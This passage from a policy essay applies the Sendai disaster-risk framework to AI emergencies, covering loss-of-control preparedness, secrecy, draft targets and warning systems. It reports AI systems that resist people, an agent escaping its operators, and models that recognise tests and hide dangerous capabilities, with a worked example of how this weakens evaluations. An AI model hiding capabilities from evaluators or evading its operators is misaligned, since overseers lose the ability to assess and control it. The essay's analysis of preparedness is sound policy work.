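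They have tried it on 13 of 65 capabilities. All but one of the 13 generally needed advance preparation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so the whole response could fail if any one of them was missing. If each of those 12 worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work at once only 28 per cent of the time.

These results are weak evidence about real governments, because the researchers themselves rated the capabilities, at most twice each. They acknowledge this and present the pilot as a demonstration of the method. The finding about gaps is still plausible, because knowing which data centre an AI system is using does little good if nobody has the authority to shut it down.

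Governments have published little about exercises for severe AI emergencies. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, suggesting that governments are underprepared for a major AI incident in the next one to three years. STPA is a safety engineering method for finding how a system of people and machines could fail. The paper suggests that AI companies share the failure scenarios they develop with STPA so that governments can use them in response plans and exercises. This would make exercises more realistic, but the companies would choose which of their own possible failures to reveal.

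Some responses have to work faster than officials can meet. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental failures, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. The paper instead recommends planned steps of increasing severity against an AI system that is resisting people, because such a system, unlike a cyclone, would adapt to each measure.

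### How AI differs from a flood or an earthquake

The Framework gives states the primary responsibility for reducing disaster risk and encourages businesses to help. A few companies create most of the hazard from AI. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most capable models in 2025. Nobody could inspect every building in an earthquake zone, but a regulator could visit 12 companies in a year.

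But the companies mostly assess their own models. Kasirzadeh pointed out in 2024 that they need to be accountable when they classify a model's risk level wrongly. Mengesha and colleagues add that published danger thresholds differ greatly between companies, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. They also note that under Anthropic's policy of February 2026, any slowdown depends on verifiable measures by its rivals. A company that slows down alone bears the burden while its competitors carry on, which is the same free-rider problem that small countries face with global projects.

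AI also changes much faster than the Framework's reviews can track. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports the UN panel's finding that the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. Under the Sendai timetable, a government may not finish reporting on an incident from January 2026 until September 2027, 20 months later. At those rates, AI systems could by then handle tasks 7 to 32 times as complex, and the plan under review might cover a kind of system that few people still used.

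Annual reporting would therefore be too slow for AI warnings, though it could still work for laws and budgets. The UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident about two months after the incident ended. A plan could also state in advance which developments would lead officials to revise it, such as an AI system evading its operators for a day. Mengesha and colleagues recommend agreed signposts of this kind. They cite 15 American planning scenarios from the mid-2000s, 12 of which concerned terrorism. The scenarios still shaped the official list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

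Secrecy is a greater obstacle for AI than for most natural hazards. A developer may want to protect a model's design, and a government may classify the model's abilities in hacking or biology, whereas data such as river levels are rarely secret. A detailed account of how an AI agent escaped could also help someone repeat the escape. If governments applied the Framework's "non-sensitive" rule to AI, they could keep most of the useful data secret.

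Some useful information can be shared without disclosing sensitive details. Mengesha and colleagues point out that allies can exchange a library of scenarios without revealing intelligence. A warning could also name the affected software and the protective steps to take while leaving out the method of attack. Inspectors would still need the full details, because a developer or government could otherwise use secrecy to hide negligence.

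The last difference is that some AI models behave differently when people test them, whereas measuring a river does not change its level. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

Suppose 10 per cent of new models have a dangerous capability, and a test detects it in 90 per cent of them and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes then has a 1.1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise the test and hide the capability, the test detects only 45 per cent of dangerous models, and a model that passes has a 5.8 per cent chance of being dangerous. Repeating the test helps little if the same models recognise it each time. Evaluators also need other evidence, such as records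 of what models do in normal use.

### Two draft targets for AI

Targets E and G suggest how governments might measure their preparations for AI emergencies. The following drafts are illustrations that imitate Sendai's wording, and no government has proposed them:

- **AI target E:** By 2030, substantially increase the number of countries that have tested a national plan for AI emergencies within the past two years.
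- **AI target G:** By 2030, substantially increase the number of countries with access to shared warnings of serious AI incidents.

Both are easy to count and avoid the main fault of a mortality target, which is that it would show success in nearly every year before a catastrophe. The first improves on Sendai's target E by requiring a test as well as a document.

Governments could meet the first target without making anyone safer. Suppose 150 countries each hold an exercise about a fake video of a minister, in which officials spend an afternoon drafting a press release and no developer, hospital or power company takes part. All 150 would count toward the target. The total could also leave out every country where companies develop the most capable models, because the target counts every country equally.

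The second target has a different weakness. Suppose every country can log in to a shared warning system, and 100 serious incidents occur in a year:

| Step | Share that gets through | Incidents remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The developer notices the incident | 60% | 60 |
| The developer reports it to a government | 50% | 30 |
| That government shares a warning | 50% | 15 |
| The country at risk can act in time | 20% | 3 |

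Access to warnings is already 100 per cent, yet only 3 of the 100 incidents lead to useful action, so giving more people a password would not help. Better monitoring by developers, a duty to report, rules on secrecy and capable local agencies would each improve one of the four steps. Because the shares multiply, doubling the share for any of the last three steps would double the number of useful warnings, while perfect monitoring by developers would raise it from 3 to 5.

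Better indicators are possible. For the first target, governments could require developers and utilities to take part in exercises and count the problems fixed between them, as with other catastrophes. For the second, the warning system's operators could send unannounced test alerts and measure how long hospitals and power companies take to respond. Inspectors could also compare the incidents developers report with their internal records.

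Even these indicators would measure preparation rather than total risk. If better plans reduced the average damage from an incident by 30 per cent while the number of incidents doubled, expected damage would rise by 40 per cent (0.7 × 2 = 1.4), yet governments would still meet both targets. AI targets would therefore need to include at least one for the hazard itself, such as the share of the most capable models that independent inspectors had examined before release.

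### Disaster agencies or regulators

One reason to involve disaster agencies is that they will have to respond anyway. If a power grid fails, people will need clean water and medical care whether or not an AI system caused the failure, and these agencies already know how to provide them. Gruetzemacher also considers resilience politically easier than slowing AI development, because it does not require competing companies or states to agree. Another reason is that prevention may fail. The UN panel wrote that stopping the Hugging Face incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents.

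Others want the effort to start earlier, with developers and their regulators. Zhang and colleagues compare the choice to fire safety and say they are more interested in "fire-resistant building codes" than in fire escapes. For AI, the equivalent of a building code would be tests for dangerous capabilities, and safety measures that developers must apply to models that have those capabilities.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, make a related criticism of the UN panel's brief. They argue that it presents the Hugging Face incident mainly as a technical failure of the model and neglects corporate oversight and liability. The criticism is only partly fair, since the immediate lesson the panel drew was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. But the question of blame matters because governments will fund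 research if they blame the model, whereas they may fine the company or require it to isolate its tests better if they hold it responsible.

UNDRR's *Risk governance* includes weak building codes among the underlying drivers of disaster risk, and Kishore calls disaster risk "socially constructed", meaning that it builds up through human choices. By the same reasoning, competition between AI companies is a driver of risk. A disaster policy that treated this competition as fixed would repeat the failure of the Yokohama and Hyogo plans to deal with underlying causes.

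The upstream view is stronger for the worst cases, where an emergency plan would help little. A disaster agency has no power to inspect a laboratory or delay a model's release. But for smaller failures, the two kinds of work do not compete much for money or staff, because AI regulators do not provide emergency services and most spending on back-up power would be worthwhile even without AI.

Regulation and emergency preparedness can compete for political attention, because a government can hold an emergency exercise and use it as an excuse not to regulate. They can also conflict over information. A regulator may promise confidentiality so that companies report their mistakes, while an emergency agency needs to warn hospitals and other countries quickly. California's emergency services office could face this problem with its first serious report, so the state should decide beforehand which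 details the office may share and with whom.
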